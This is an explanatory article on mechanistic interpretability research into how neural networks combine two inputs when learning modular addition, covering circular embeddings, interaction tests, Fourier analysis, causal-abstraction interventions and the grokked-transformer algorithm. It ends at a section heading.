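# Whether neural networks learn to combine their inputs, and not only to represent each one

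## Representing inputs and combining them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Inside the network, every input becomes a list of numbers. To find out what a network has learned, researchers often start by checking whether similar inputs have similar lists, or whether the lists follow some familiar order. A per-input representation is the list that the network gives to one input, whatever the other inputs are. In many tasks the answer depends on two or more inputs together, so the network also has to combine their representations. Even well-organized representations don't show whether the network combines them correctly, or how.

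Modular addition is the usual small task for studying this. One adds two whole numbers, divides by a fixed number p (the modulus) and keeps the remainder. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example 8+6=2 (mod 12), as on a clock, where six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock. The task is useful because all the possible questions fit in a table with p rows and p columns, so a researcher can check a trained network on every one, which is impossible with photographs or sentences.

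### From a pair of numbers to an answer

The network receives 8 as a "one-hot" vector, a list of p numbers with a 1 in the position reserved for 8 and a 0 everywhere else, rather than as a quantity. These vectors are all equally far apart, so nothing in the input shows that 8 is next to 9. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) compare the task to a Sudoku in *Grokking*, the paper that named the tendency of some networks to generalize long after they fit the training data. Training supplies some cells of the table, and the network has to fill in the rest, which are the held-out pairs. Both numbers in a held-out pair normally appear in training, but never with each other, so an unfamiliar number can't explain a wrong answer.

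The first set of weights turns each one-hot vector into an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. The later steps vary between networks. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Its input is the sequence "a b =", with p=113, and the answer comes out at the equals sign. Attention adds a weighted mix of the vectors at a and b to the vector at the equals sign, with weights computed from the vectors themselves. Next comes the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which has 512 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A last set of weights turns the neurons' values into p scores, called logits, one for each candidate answer. The candidate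 with the largest logit is the network's answer. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 pairs and tested it on the rest.

Other designs omit attention. The network in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) concatenates the two one-hot vectors and passes them through a single ReLU layer, then directly to the logits. Each neuron still combines the two numbers before the ReLU, since its weighted sum has one term from a and one from b.

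### Numbers on a circle

After training, the embeddings often have a striking order. Pick a whole number k and set w = 2πk/p. Part of the embedding of a is then, to a good approximation, the pair

(cos wa, sin wa),

which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. With p=12 and k=1 the points are the hours on a clock face, 30° apart. With k=5 the same twelve places fill up in another order, and neighbouring numbers sit 150° apart. Most of the experiments use a prime p, for which every k from 1 to p−1 gives each number a place of its own, and a network typically uses several values of k at once. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular layout a "robust empirical regularity" of modular-addition studies. The one-hot inputs contain no circle, so the order has to come from the answers in the training data.

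A circle obviously suits a task that wraps around. On the clock face 8 lies at 240° and 6 at 180°. The angles add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the place of 2. But the two points serve subtraction just as well: 240° minus 180° is 60°, and that is again the place of 2. So 8+6 and 8−6 agree modulo 12, and a network that had learned to subtract would get this cell of the addition table right. (With 8 and 3 the two operations part ways, at 11 and 5.) The formulas are about as close as formulas can be:

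cos(w(a+b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

cos(w(a−b)) = cos wa · cos wb + sin wa · sin wb

Both use the same products of the same four numbers and differ in one sign, which has to come from the weights after the embedding.

A network can represent numbers on a circle without doing arithmetic on them. If each number has its own point, the p² pairs give p² different inputs to the next layer. Projected onto almost any direction, these inputs fall at p² different positions on a line. A ReLU layer can compute any piecewise-linear function of that position, so it can produce the correct table entry for every pair. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) uses the fact that such a function with K bends needs at most K+2 neurons, and the same bends can serve all p logits. About p² neurons are therefore enough to reproduce any table, even one with random entries. Training may well avoid this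 wasteful solution, but the input code doesn't rule it out.

Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, trained small transformers on several operations modulo 97. Addition and subtraction led to similar embeddings, with a few frequencies dominating in each, and a frozen embedding from one operation sped up learning of the other. They also froze the network body, leaving only the embedding and output weights trainable. A body that had learned addition could not then learn subtraction, and Furuta and colleagues suggest that the two algorithms differ significantly. That inference is shaky, because a frozen body that had learned subtraction couldn't relearn subtraction either. The evidence that the two operations can share an input code is much stronger.

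### Why separate processing fails

Suppose a network works out whatever it likes about a, separately works out whatever it likes about b, and only adds the two results at the end. Each half can be as deep and as elaborate as one wants. The logit of candidate c is then

L_c(a,b) = g_c(a) + h_c(b),

an additive function: one part depends only on a and the other only on b. No network of this form gets the whole table right, and the proof is short.

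Fix a shift d and look at the candidate a+b+d, which is off from the correct answer by d (all sums are modulo p). What is its average logit over the p² cells? Take the g part first and hold a still. As b runs through its p values, a+b+d runs through every candidate exactly once, so the g terms add up to the sum of g_c(a) over all c, and d has dropped out. Holding b still does the same for the h part. The average is

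(1/p²) · [ Σ_a Σ_c g_c(a) + Σ_b Σ_c h_c(b) ]

whatever d is, and d=0 is the correct answer. So over the full table the correct answer has exactly the same average logit as the answer that is off by one, or by any other fixed amount. If the correct answer had the largest logit in every cell, its average would have to be higher. At least one cell must therefore come out wrong or tied.

With p=2 one can see this by hand. The table is 0+0=0, 0+1=1, 1+0=1 and 1+1=0, which logicians call exclusive or. Let D(a,b) be the logit of 1 minus the logit of 0. If both logits are additive then so is D, and D(a,b) = u(a)+v(b) for some u and v. The network needs D(0,0) and D(1,1) to be negative and D(0,1) and D(1,0) to be positive. But

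D(0,0) + D(1,1) = u(0)+u(1)+v(0)+v(1) = D(0,1) + D(1,0),

and a single number can't be both negative and positive.

The review *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) shows the same limitation by fitting a one-layer linear network to exclusive or, where the best fit outputs ½ on all four inputs. Something similar happens with a p × p table that has 1 in every cell where a+b=c and 0 elsewhere. Each row and column holds a single 1, so the best additive fit is the constant 1/p. All the variation between cells is therefore interaction, the part of a function of two inputs that remains after subtracting its best additive fit.

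Despite the proof, an additive network can still get slightly more than half of the table right. If a, b and c are treated as ordinary numbers from 0 to p−1, then L_c = 2c(a+b) − c² is additive, and its largest value is at c = a+b whenever the ordinary sum is below p. This gives the right answer in p(p+1)/2 of the p² cells. For p=2, the correct answer leads by 1 in three cells and trails by 3 in the fourth, so the leads cancel, as the proof requires. Fifty per cent accuracy on a table with a hundred possible answers is far above chance, but a network can reach it without any interaction between its inputs. A test that used only sums below p would not reveal the errors.

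A network can combine its inputs by adding them, as long as it then applies a nonlinear function to the sum. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) gives a construction with two neurons. The first adds the angles 2πa/p and 2πb/p, then takes the sine of the sum. The second shifts the angles so that its sine equals the cosine of the sum. The output weights combine the two into logits cos(2π(a+b−c)/p), which are largest at the correct c. Attention in a transformer can also supply the nonlinearity, because it multiplies a vector that depends on one number by a weight that depends on another.

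*Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) contains one apparent counterexample. It shows that a completely linear model with circular embeddings can almost add modulo 67, but the model has two outputs for every answer, on opposite sides of a circle. Adding the two outputs makes them cancel, and picking the larger one is already a nonlinear step on the mixed inputs. Pearce and colleagues use a ReLU to merge them.

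### Good codes, right answers and stated operations

A network may represent each input well, produce correct outputs on held-out pairs, and compute those outputs by an explicitly described operation, such as adding angles. These three claims are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence.

A network can represent its inputs well and still give wrong answers, because the representation doesn't determine the later weights. Pearce and colleagues report a small model, trained without the usual pressure to keep weights small, that begins to generalize and then switches to memorizing, even though its embeddings are periodic. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, reports a more extreme case in one-layer ReLU networks trained on addition modulo 97 with some training labels deliberately corrupted. With 30% of the labels wrong, accuracy on held-out pairs was 0.40%,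 worse than the roughly 1% expected from guessing. Yet many neurons still had input weights that rose and fell periodically with a and b. In the strongly periodic neurons, the input and output waves were even aligned as addition requires. When Swaroop replaced every neuron's weights with clean waves of the same frequency and alignment, the rebuilt network got 95.8% of the held-out pairs right.

The weights can therefore contain much of the right operation even when nearly all the outputs are wrong. However, the 95.8% figure is for the rebuilt network, not the original trained one, and so many training labels were false that the training target was not quite addition. Pearce and colleagues describe a less dramatic case, but one in which the training target matches the intended operation more closely.

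Networks can give right answers without an orderly code for their inputs. Furuta and colleagues trained transformers with frozen random embeddings, and the networks still learned to add, subtract and multiply on held-out pairs. For small operation tables, then, *Prime Fourier Embeddings* (2026) goes too far in holding that "no amount of training can recover structure that is absent from the input". The labels carry structure too, although a helpful code may make learning faster, as it did in Furuta and colleagues' transfer experiments.

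Perfect accuracy also doesn't show how a network combines its inputs. *Learning through Internalization* constructs a network for addition modulo N that uses no circular representation. The two numbers enter as plain magnitudes, and a ReLU layer of at most 4N+2 neurons turns their sum into a staircase that drops back to zero at N. This network gives the same answers as one that adds angles. Even when a network has perfect accuracy and represents its inputs on circles, the operation can remain uncertain. Zhong and colleagues propose two procedures, Clock and Pizza, that start from the same circles and combine them differently, though *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) disputes that the two are distinct.

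Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* that a large language model's input-output behaviour is thin evidence about its mechanism, and that finding information inside a network does not show that the network uses it. They compare this to throwing block letters into a pond, where a good enough decoder could recover the word from the ripples but the pond does nothing with the word. For modular addition, a researcher can record an activation for every pair of inputs and look at how it varies with both, for instance with a two-dimensional Fourier transform, which splits the table of activations into waves. This only describes the activations. To show that the network uses a proposed operation, the researcher has to change an internal value and check that the answer shifts as the operation implies.

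## Tests that vary both inputs at once

A test of how a network combines two numbers has to vary both. Varying a while b stays fixed covers only one line of the table, which some additive function will always match perfectly. The tests below run roughly from the weakest, which needs only a count of right and wrong answers, to the strongest, which involves changing values inside the network.

### Held-out pairs and their mirror images

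High accuracy on held-out pairs rules out a network that has only stored an answer for each ordered pair in its training set, but memorization can still explain some correct answers because a+b equals b+a. If (8,6) is in the training set and (6,8) is held out, a network that has memorized "8 and 6 give 2" in addition mod 12 gets the held-out pair right without having learned anything about sums. Transformers easily do this because they use the same embedding for a number in either position.

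*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* measures the size of the leak. Its transformers trained on a random 20% of the pairs modulo 113, so about a fifth of the held-out pairs had their mirror image in the training set. When the networks first got every training pair right, they also got 28% of those mirrored pairs right, but only 0.06% of the other held-out pairs. Their accuracy on all held-out pairs together was about 6%, several times the 0.9% expected from guessing, even though they got almost no new combinations right. With modulus 61, most of the networks got 90% of the mirrored pairs right within about 500 updates, but typically needed 3,500 to get half of the others right.

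Putting both orders of a pair on the same side of the split fixes this, but leaves the network with fewer separate facts to learn from. At modulus 61, a third of the table drawn at random contains over a thousand distinct unordered pairs, but only 622 if every pair is kept with its mirror. The one network trained on the 622 did not generalize within 15,000 updates. Training on 55% of the table brought the count back to about 1,040 pairs, and nine of ten runs ended above 99% accuracy on held-out pairs, with the tenth just below that.

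Even a clean split gives only a score, which doesn't show whether the network's errors come from failing to combine the numbers or from combining them incorrectly.

### Four corners of a rectangle

Take two values of each input, a and a′, b and b′. They pick out four cells of the table, the corners of a rectangle. For any quantity f that the network computes from the pair, such as a logit or the activation of one neuron, the mixed difference is

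M = f(a,b) − f(a′,b) − f(a,b′) + f(a′,b′).

If f(a,b) = g(a)+h(b), then g(a), g(a′), h(b) and h(b′) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, and M is zero. So a single rectangle with M ≠ 0 proves that f has an interaction. In the other direction, setting a′ = b′ = 0 and M = 0 gives

f(a,b) = f(a,0) + f(0,b) − f(0,0),

which is additive. To establish that f has no interaction at all, it is therefore enough to check the (p−1)² rectangles with one corner at (0,0).

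For example, the ideal table for the candidate answer 2 modulo 12 has a 1 in every cell where a+b = 2 and a 0 in every other cell. The cell (8,6) holds a 1. Its neighbours (9,6), (8,7) and (9,7) belong to the answers 3, 3 and 4, so they hold 0s, which gives M = 1.

*AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) uses this test in a program that searches for the formula behind a set of measurements. The program first trains a network to approximate the unknown formula. It then predicts the network's output at one corner of a rectangle from the outputs at the other three, and treats any mismatch as evidence against splitting the formula into a sum of two parts. Udrescu and colleagues warn that the network's fit can be quite poor where training data are sparse, so the mismatch there may have nothing to do with the formula. This matters less when studying the network itself, because its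 errors are then part of what is being studied.

The result depends on the choice of f. Turning logits into probabilities involves exponentials and a division, so a network with perfectly additive logits still has interactions in its probabilities. Adding the same amount to every candidate's logit in one cell changes M without changing any answer, so it's safer to test the difference between two candidates' logits than the raw logits. The choice of rectangles also matters. A ReLU neuron whose input is g(a)+h(b) outputs that sum unchanged wherever it is positive, so M is zero on any rectangle where all four sums are positive. The interaction can appear only on rectangles where some sums are positive and others are negative.

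A nonzero M also doesn't show which operation the network computes. For ordinary multiplication, M is (a−a′)(b−b′). M has the same typical size for cos(w(a+b)) as for cos(w(a−b)), so a network that subtracts does as well on this test as one that adds.

### Moving along a constant sum

Adding k to one number and subtracting it from the other leaves their sum unchanged, as in 8+6, 9+5 and 10+4. The shift test compares f(a+k, b−k) with f(a, b), taking both inputs mod p. The two are equal for every a, b and k exactly when f depends only on a+b mod p. Udrescu and colleagues use this comparison to look for symmetries. Their program moves to another point with the same x+y and records how much f changes, and does the same for x−y, xy and x/y.

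A function of the difference, such as cos(w(a−b)), no longer passes the test, because shifting the inputs to (a+k, b−k) turns it into cos(w(a−b+2k)), which is a different number in most cells. The companion test uses f(a+k, b+k) and identifies functions of the difference instead.

Any non-constant function that passes the shift test must have an interaction. The rows and columns of its table all have the same average, as in the table for a single candidate answer, so the best additive fit is a constant.

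A network can pass the shift test without getting any answers right, for example by answering a+b+1 in every cell. A network that answers every cell correctly can still fail, because it may favour the correct answer by a wide margin in one cell and a narrow one in another. (Zhong and colleagues use such variation in their "distance irrelevance" measure, which they pair with a comparison of gradients called "gradient symmetricity".) A failure in a hidden neuron is even weaker evidence. The products cos wa · cos wb and sin wa · sin wb both fail the test, but their difference is cos(w(a+b)), which passes. If two neurons compute the two products, the next set of weights only has to subtract one from the other.

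### Splitting the whole table into waves

With all p² values of f available, one can skip the choice of rectangles and shifts. The two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites the table as a sum of waves, one for each pair of frequencies r and s between 0 and p−1. The coefficient of each wave is

F(r,s) = (1/p) · Σ f(a,b) · e^(−2πi(ra+sb)/p),

where the sum runs over all pairs. (The complex exponential is a compact way of keeping a cosine and a sine together.) The transform loses nothing, and the squared sizes of the coefficients add up to the sum of the squared table entries. One can therefore divide the "energy" of f, meaning this sum of squares, among different kinds of dependence. For p = 113 the 12,769 coefficients divide as follows:

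| Frequencies (r,s) | What the wave depends on | Number of coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | nothing; this is the average | 1 |
| (r,0) and (0,s) | one input only | 224 |
| (k,k) | a+b only | 112 |
| (k,−k) | a−b only | 112 |
| all the rest | both inputs, in some other mixture | 12,320 |

The first two rows of the table make up the best additive fit, and the other three make up the interaction. The split between sum and difference needs an odd modulus. With p = 12 and k = 6, for example, the wave is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. Since a+b and a−b are always both even or both odd, the same wave would count as both a sum component and a difference component.

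*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* condenses the transform into one number for a layer, the Fourier fraction. The calculation starts by subtracting each neuron's average over all pairs from its activations. The energy that remains is the centred energy. The Fourier fraction is the share of it, added up over all neurons, that lies in functions of a+b alone:

A_H = Σ_neurons Σ_(k≠0) |F(k,k)|² / Σ_neurons Σ_((r,s)≠(0,0)) |F(r,s)|².

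One can compute the numerator without a Fourier transform by replacing each centred activation with its average over the p pairs that have the same sum, then adding up the squares.

Three functions show how the score works. Let p be odd and w = 2πk/p, with k between 1 and p−1.

The additive function cos wa + cos wb scores 0. For a fixed sum s, b equals s−a, so as a takes each of its values, b does too, and both cosines average to zero.

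The product cos(wa) · cos(wb) scores one half because it equals ½cos(w(a+b)) + ½cos(w(a−b)), two waves of equal size, and only the first depends on the sum a + b.

The function cos(w(a+b)) scores 1 because it has the same value in all cells with the same sum, so averaging over those cells changes nothing.

It would be a mistake to read the score as a grade for the network. Suppose a neuron adds cos wa and cos wb and then squares the result, as neurons do in some theoretical work on this task. The output is

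1 + cos(w(a+b)) + cos(w(a−b)) + ½cos(2wa) + ½cos(2wb).

After centring, the squared amplitudes are 1, 1, ¼ and ¼, so the sum component gets 1 out of 2.5, or 0.4. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* gives the same value for the whole squaring network with the largest possible margin between the right answer and the others. An ideal network can therefore score 0.4, while a layer can score 1 even if the network gets every answer wrong, because the fraction doesn't depend on the output weights. Neurons with large activations also count for more, and the fraction can rise without any growth in the sum component if the other components shrink.

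### The Fourier fraction during training

*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* examines whether a network can keep learning while its training loss hardly changes. The loss depends on how confident the network is in the right answers, not just whether it gets them right, so it can level off well above zero even when every training answer is correct. In the main experiment, 20 networks with one layer of 512 ReLU neurons learned addition modulo 31 from 768 pairs, with 193 held out. Before training these 20, the researchers used trial runs to choose the settings and a window of training, from update 4,500 to 12,000.

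Inside the window, training accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss varied by less than 8%. Held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 91.7% and 98.4%, and the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to about 0.12. The Fourier fraction rose mostly because other activity shrank. The total centred energy fell to about a fifth of its earlier value, while the part that depends on a+b grew by only 22–31%.

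The researchers also fitted new output weights to the hidden activations every 500 updates, using only the training pairs. These weights got 90% of the held-out pairs right by update 6,500 in every run, more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output weights did. For a long stretch, then, the network's answers understated how much the hidden layer had learned. Accuracy on held-out pairs depends on both the hidden layer and the output weights, so a low score doesn't show which is at fault.

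These results depend a good deal on the training recipe. Each update had a fixed length however small the gradient was, so the weights kept moving when the loss was flat. Networks with three to five hidden layers met a similar criterion, set in advance, in 117 of 120 runs at modulus 31. With the rest of the recipe unchanged, no run succeeded after the researchers changed the modulus to 23, doubled the width or switched to a more ordinary update rule. With the ordinary rule, the networks still generalized, but the loss fell while they did. After the researchers retuned the recipe for moduli 47 and 61, 155 of 160 runs met a looser criterion and 9 met the original one.

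The paper also proves in two cases that flat loss, a growing Fourier fraction and late generalization can occur together. Both proofs start from specially constructed weights, and neither shows that ordinary random weights would lead to the same result. In one, held-out accuracy rises from zero to nearly perfect while the Fourier fraction increases at every step but stays of order 1/p. That is about the same as the fraction for a random direction in the space of tables, 1/(p+1), so a network with a tiny Fourier fraction may still be able to add.

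The transformers trained on addition modulo 113 show the same thing with ordinary starting weights. Their final accuracy was at least 99.9%, and the Fourier fraction of the last vector before the output weights rose by about 0.8. The fraction for the MLP neurons, one step earlier, ended at 0.03–0.04, so measuring only the neurons would have shown little sign that the network had learned addition. The neurons contain many waves, and the weights that follow keep mostly those that depend on the sum.

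### From a complete table to an algorithm

The p² cells cover every possible input, so getting them all right settles how a network behaves on the task, but not which algorithm it uses. It could, for example, add angles, look up each pair, or compute the difference D = a−b and then D+2b, which equals a+b. For 8+6 modulo 12, the last method computes D = 2, then 2+12 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 2. These three methods differ only in the values they compute along the way, so telling them apart requires changing those values.

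The simplest change is an ablation, which deletes part of an activation. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* applies one to transformers trained on addition modulo 113, keeping only 8 of the 56 frequencies in the logits. On held-out pairs (a, b) whose mirror (b, a) was also absent from training, the trimmed logits reached 50% accuracy about 800 updates before the full logits did. The discarded frequencies mostly carried memorized training answers, which outweighed the sum that the network was already computing. Nanda and colleagues' restricted and excluded losses also keep or remove chosen frequencies. Ablation shows whether a part matters, but not what value it holds. It may also leave the network in a state that no real input would produce, which makes a wrong answer hard to interpret.

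An interchange intervention avoids most of this by inserting a value the network itself computed on another input. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three digits. The hypothesis is that some group of neurons holds the sum of the first two digits. To test it, the experimenter runs the network on (4,5,6), saves that group's activations, and pastes them into a run on (1,2,3). If the hypothesis is right, the answer changes from 6 to 4+5+3 = 12.

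In a modular addition task, one swap can help show whether neurons hold a combination of inputs or a single input. Suppose the task is a+b+c modulo 12, the base run uses (8,6,3), with answer 5, and the donor run uses (5,4,10), with answer 7. The test pastes the values of some neurons from the donor run into the base run. If those neurons hold a+b, the new answer is 9+3, which is 0 modulo 12. If they hold only a, it is 5+6+3, or 2, and if they hold only b, it is 8+4+3, or 3. An answer of 7 would mean that the swap copied the donor's whole result, and an answer of 5 would mean that it made no difference. The third number helps separate a+b from the final answer. With only two numbers, they would be the same, and pasting in an entire late layer from another run always carries over the final answer.

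The framework behind these swaps is called causal abstraction. Researchers write the proposed algorithm as a diagram of variables, each computed from earlier ones, and assign a group of neurons to each variable. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the diagram always has the same effect on the answer as the matching swap in the network. Three digits give a thousand possible inputs and a million swaps, so in practice researchers test a sample. They report the interchange intervention accuracy, which *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines as the proportion of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

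A probe for a+b is much weaker evidence, because a probe can succeed on information that has no effect on the output. Geiger and colleagues constructed a small network where this happens. They also applied the swaps to two language networks trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences with many words like "every", "no" and "not". The network with 88% accuracy partly followed the logical structure used to generate the sentences, while the one with 46% accuracy showed no such structure.

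### When the map is too flexible

A network rarely reserves particular neurons for one variable. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) therefore describes a more general kind of swap, which applies an invertible map to the activations, exchanges some of the new coordinates, and then maps back. The simplest maps are rotations. Researchers usually find the map by training it until the swaps give the answers that the algorithm predicts. This training raises a serious objection, because the map might be performing the computation that the test attributes to the network.

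Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. For the proof to hold, the possible inputs must be countable, different inputs must have different activations in every layer, each possible answer must be reachable from some setting of every layer, and the network must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Real networks seem to meet these conditions, at least roughly.

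The reason is easiest to see in modular addition. If all p² input pairs (a, b) have different activations, a complex enough map can act as a lookup table. It can identify the pair from the activation and write D = a−b into one coordinate, even if the network never computes a difference. After D is swapped, the inverse map can return any activation that gives the answer D+2b. Every swap then produces the predicted answer, even though only the map implements the algorithm being tested.

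Sutter and colleagues then showed that training can find such maps. One of their tasks was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The algorithm under test had a variable for the order of the names. With flexible nonlinear maps, the swaps worked perfectly in language models with random weights. They also worked in two small trained models that couldn't do the task. In a separate experiment with a network that compares pairs of vectors, certain variables seemed hard to manipulate in the last layer when the maps were rotations, but not when they were nonlinear.

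One response is to allow only linear maps. In the largest of these language models, a linear map's score tracked the model's accuracy through training, while an eight-layer nonlinear map scored close to perfect from the start. This result supports using linear maps, although Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify the preference. The restriction also excludes networks that encode something nonlinearly.

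Linear maps can also give misleading results. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes a language model with one extra neuron that affects nothing downstream. Suppose that this neuron records the gender of a sentence's subject, while another direction in the activations controls whether the verb is singular or plural. A linear map can choose the direction halfway between the two. If the donor and base sentences differ by 2 in the extra neuron and agree in number, replacing the base's value along the halfway direction with the donor's moves both coordinates by 1. The shift in the number direction can change the verb, which makes gender appear to control plurality even though it doesn't.

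A better safeguard is to test the map on inputs that weren't used to fit it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that the map under which a network implements an algorithm should also cover an open-ended range of new inputs. The results of Sutter and colleagues give this some support. Their maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, but when the training and test sentences shared no names, accuracy on the test swaps was low, as would be expected if the maps worked as lookup tables.

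The full table of modular addition is too small to test an open-ended range of inputs, but it allows a stricter precaution because the Fourier transform defines the sum component before anyone looks at the answers. Swapping only that component of a layer between two runs should change each run's answer to the other run's sum. Swapping everything in the layer except that component should leave both answers unchanged. The researcher chooses the layer and frequencies but fits nothing else, so a success is much harder to attribute to the map.

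## The transformer that learned modular addition late in training

Much of what researchers know about how networks add modulo p began with an odd training curve. Power and colleagues trained small transformers to complete the tables of twelve operations. Nine were arithmetic modulo 97, from x+y to x³+xy²+y, and three combined permutations of five objects. In their most extreme run, they trained the network on half of the division table. It got nearly every training cell right within 1,000 updates, but made almost no progress on held-out cells until update 100,000 and needed close to a million updates to get nearly all of them right.

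The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. For one of the permutation operations, when networks trained on 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the data raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to the training, though the network in the million-update run generalized without it. On some operations, the networks didn't generalize at all. With x³+xy²+y, they only memorized, even when trained on 95% of the table.

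Power and colleagues also plotted the output weights, which hold one vector for each possible answer. In some addition networks these vectors formed a ring, and repeatedly adding 8 traced a line around it. The plot shows how the network arranges the answers, but not how it computes an answer from a pair of numbers.

### An algorithm made of waves

Nanda and colleagues analyzed the small transformer described earlier, which adds modulo 113. It had one layer, embeddings of 128 numbers and four attention heads (parallel attention steps with separate weights). Each update used all the training pairs, which were 30% of all possible pairs, so one update was one epoch. Weight decay shrank each weight by 0.1% per update. The network soon got every training pair right, but took about 10,000 epochs to reach nearly 100% accuracy on the held-out pairs.

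The algorithm that they read from the finished network starts with the circular embeddings described earlier, with w = 2πk/113. Only five values of k matter much, namely 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which they call the key frequencies. For each one, attention and the neurons multiply the waves of a by the waves of b. Combining the products gives cos(w(a+b)), by the formula shown earlier, and also

sin(w(a+b)) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

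The output weights then compare this angle with the angle of each candidate c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) · cos wc + sin(w(a+b)) · sin wc

For a given candidate answer c, cos wc and sin wc are fixed numbers that can be stored in the weights. This step therefore needs only a weighted sum. The result is largest when c is the correct answer. Finally, the network adds up the waves for all five frequencies to get the logit of c.

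A single frequency would be enough to put the correct answer first, but by a very small margin. With k=14, a candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer, because 14·8 = 112 is almost a multiple of 113. With k=35, the same candidate scores −0.990. If all five waves had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the next-highest candidates, which are off by 16, would score about 2.6.

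Some of the multiplication happens in attention. The equals sign pays almost no attention to itself, so each head puts a weight A on the first number and 1−A on the second. In every head A is close to ½ plus a wave of a minus the same wave of b. Take the simplest case, A = ½ + α(cos wa − cos wb), and suppose that the head passes on the sines of the two numbers. Its output is

A · sin wa + (1−A) · sin wb = ½(sin wa + sin wb) + α(cos wa − cos wb)(sin wa − sin wb).

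Multiplying out the last product gives −α · sin(w(a+b)) plus terms that each depend on only one of the two numbers. The attention weight is additive, so the interaction comes entirely from that product.

However, only two of the four heads do this, for k=35 and k=52. The other two have weights that vary in opposite directions and pass on nearly the same vectors, so their products cancel and together they output only the sum of the two embeddings. So the neurons must do most of the multiplying for k=14, 41 and 42.

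### Evidence about single numbers and about pairs

Several kinds of evidence support this algorithm, but only some of them concern how the network combines a and b. In the table below, "variance explained" is the share of a quantity's variation that the stated formula reproduces.

| What Nanda and colleagues examined | What it concerns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | one input number | 6 of 56 frequencies have a noticeable size |
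| Output weights | one candidate answer | ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, leave an error under 0.55% |
| Attention weights | both inputs, but additively | differences of waves explain 97.9–99.1% of the variance |
| Single neurons | the pair | for 433 of 512, products and squares at one frequency explain over 85% |
| Neurons, along the ten directions that the output weights read | the pair | cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explains 93.2–98.2% |
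| Logits | the pair | five waves cos(w(a+b−c)) explain 95% |

The embeddings alone would have given a slightly wrong picture, because the later layers make little use of the sixth frequency. They would also have left open whether the network adds or subtracts. The neurons settle that. Along the direction that feeds the cosine wave for k=14, their combined activation is about

44.6 · cos wa · cos wb − 43.6 · sin wa · sin wb.

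The two coefficients are nearly equal and have a minus sign between them, so this is a wave in a+b rather than a−b. This is better evidence than a successful probe, because the direction comes from the output weights, so the network itself uses it, and nobody trained it to find a+b.

Ablations confirm that these components matter. The network's loss on held-out pairs was originally 2.4·10⁻⁷, meaning that it gave the correct answer a probability of about 0.9999998. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions from the neurons' activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 candidates the same probability (4.73). When they instead kept only the waves in a+b at the key frequencies, the loss fell by 77%, so deleting the rest did no harm. The improvement itself matters little, because the network was already answering practically everything correctly.

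Four more runs from different random starting weights gave the same result, each with a different set of three or four key frequencies. The fit is looser in some variants. In a network trained on 80% of the pairs, a two-frequency version of the five-wave formula explained only 64% of the variance in the logits, although over 99.95% of its answers were right. Nanda and colleagues still count it as a variation of the same algorithm.

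The variants that reveal most about how codes relate to operations were trained without weight decay but with dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training. The researchers measured how far the embeddings concentrate on a few frequencies with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 if one dominates. It was 0.68–0.78 for networks trained on addition modulo 109 with weight decay, but only 0.20–0.26 for three networks trained with a dropout rate of one half. These three still combined their embeddings in a way that was much tidier than the embeddings themselves. They got over 99.95% of the answers right, and waves in a+b−c explained 86–89% of the variance in their logits.

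### What the neurons' outputs leave open

When Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of the 433 well-fitted neurons with the fitted formulas, the loss rose by just 3%. The formulas therefore accurately summarize those neurons' outputs, but they don't explain how the neurons compute those outputs, since a ReLU layer has no step that multiplies two cosines. Fitting the formulas also requires running the network on every pair of inputs first, so for this layer the explanation is closer to a compressed table of outputs than to a derivation from the weights.

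This matters most for the three frequencies whose products attention hardly supplies. For them, the central step of the algorithm happens inside the layer that the analysis describes only by its inputs and outputs. Later work derives the products from the neurons' weights. Zhong and colleagues' Pizza procedure shows that circular embeddings can also lead to correct answers by a different method.

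### When the combining circuit forms

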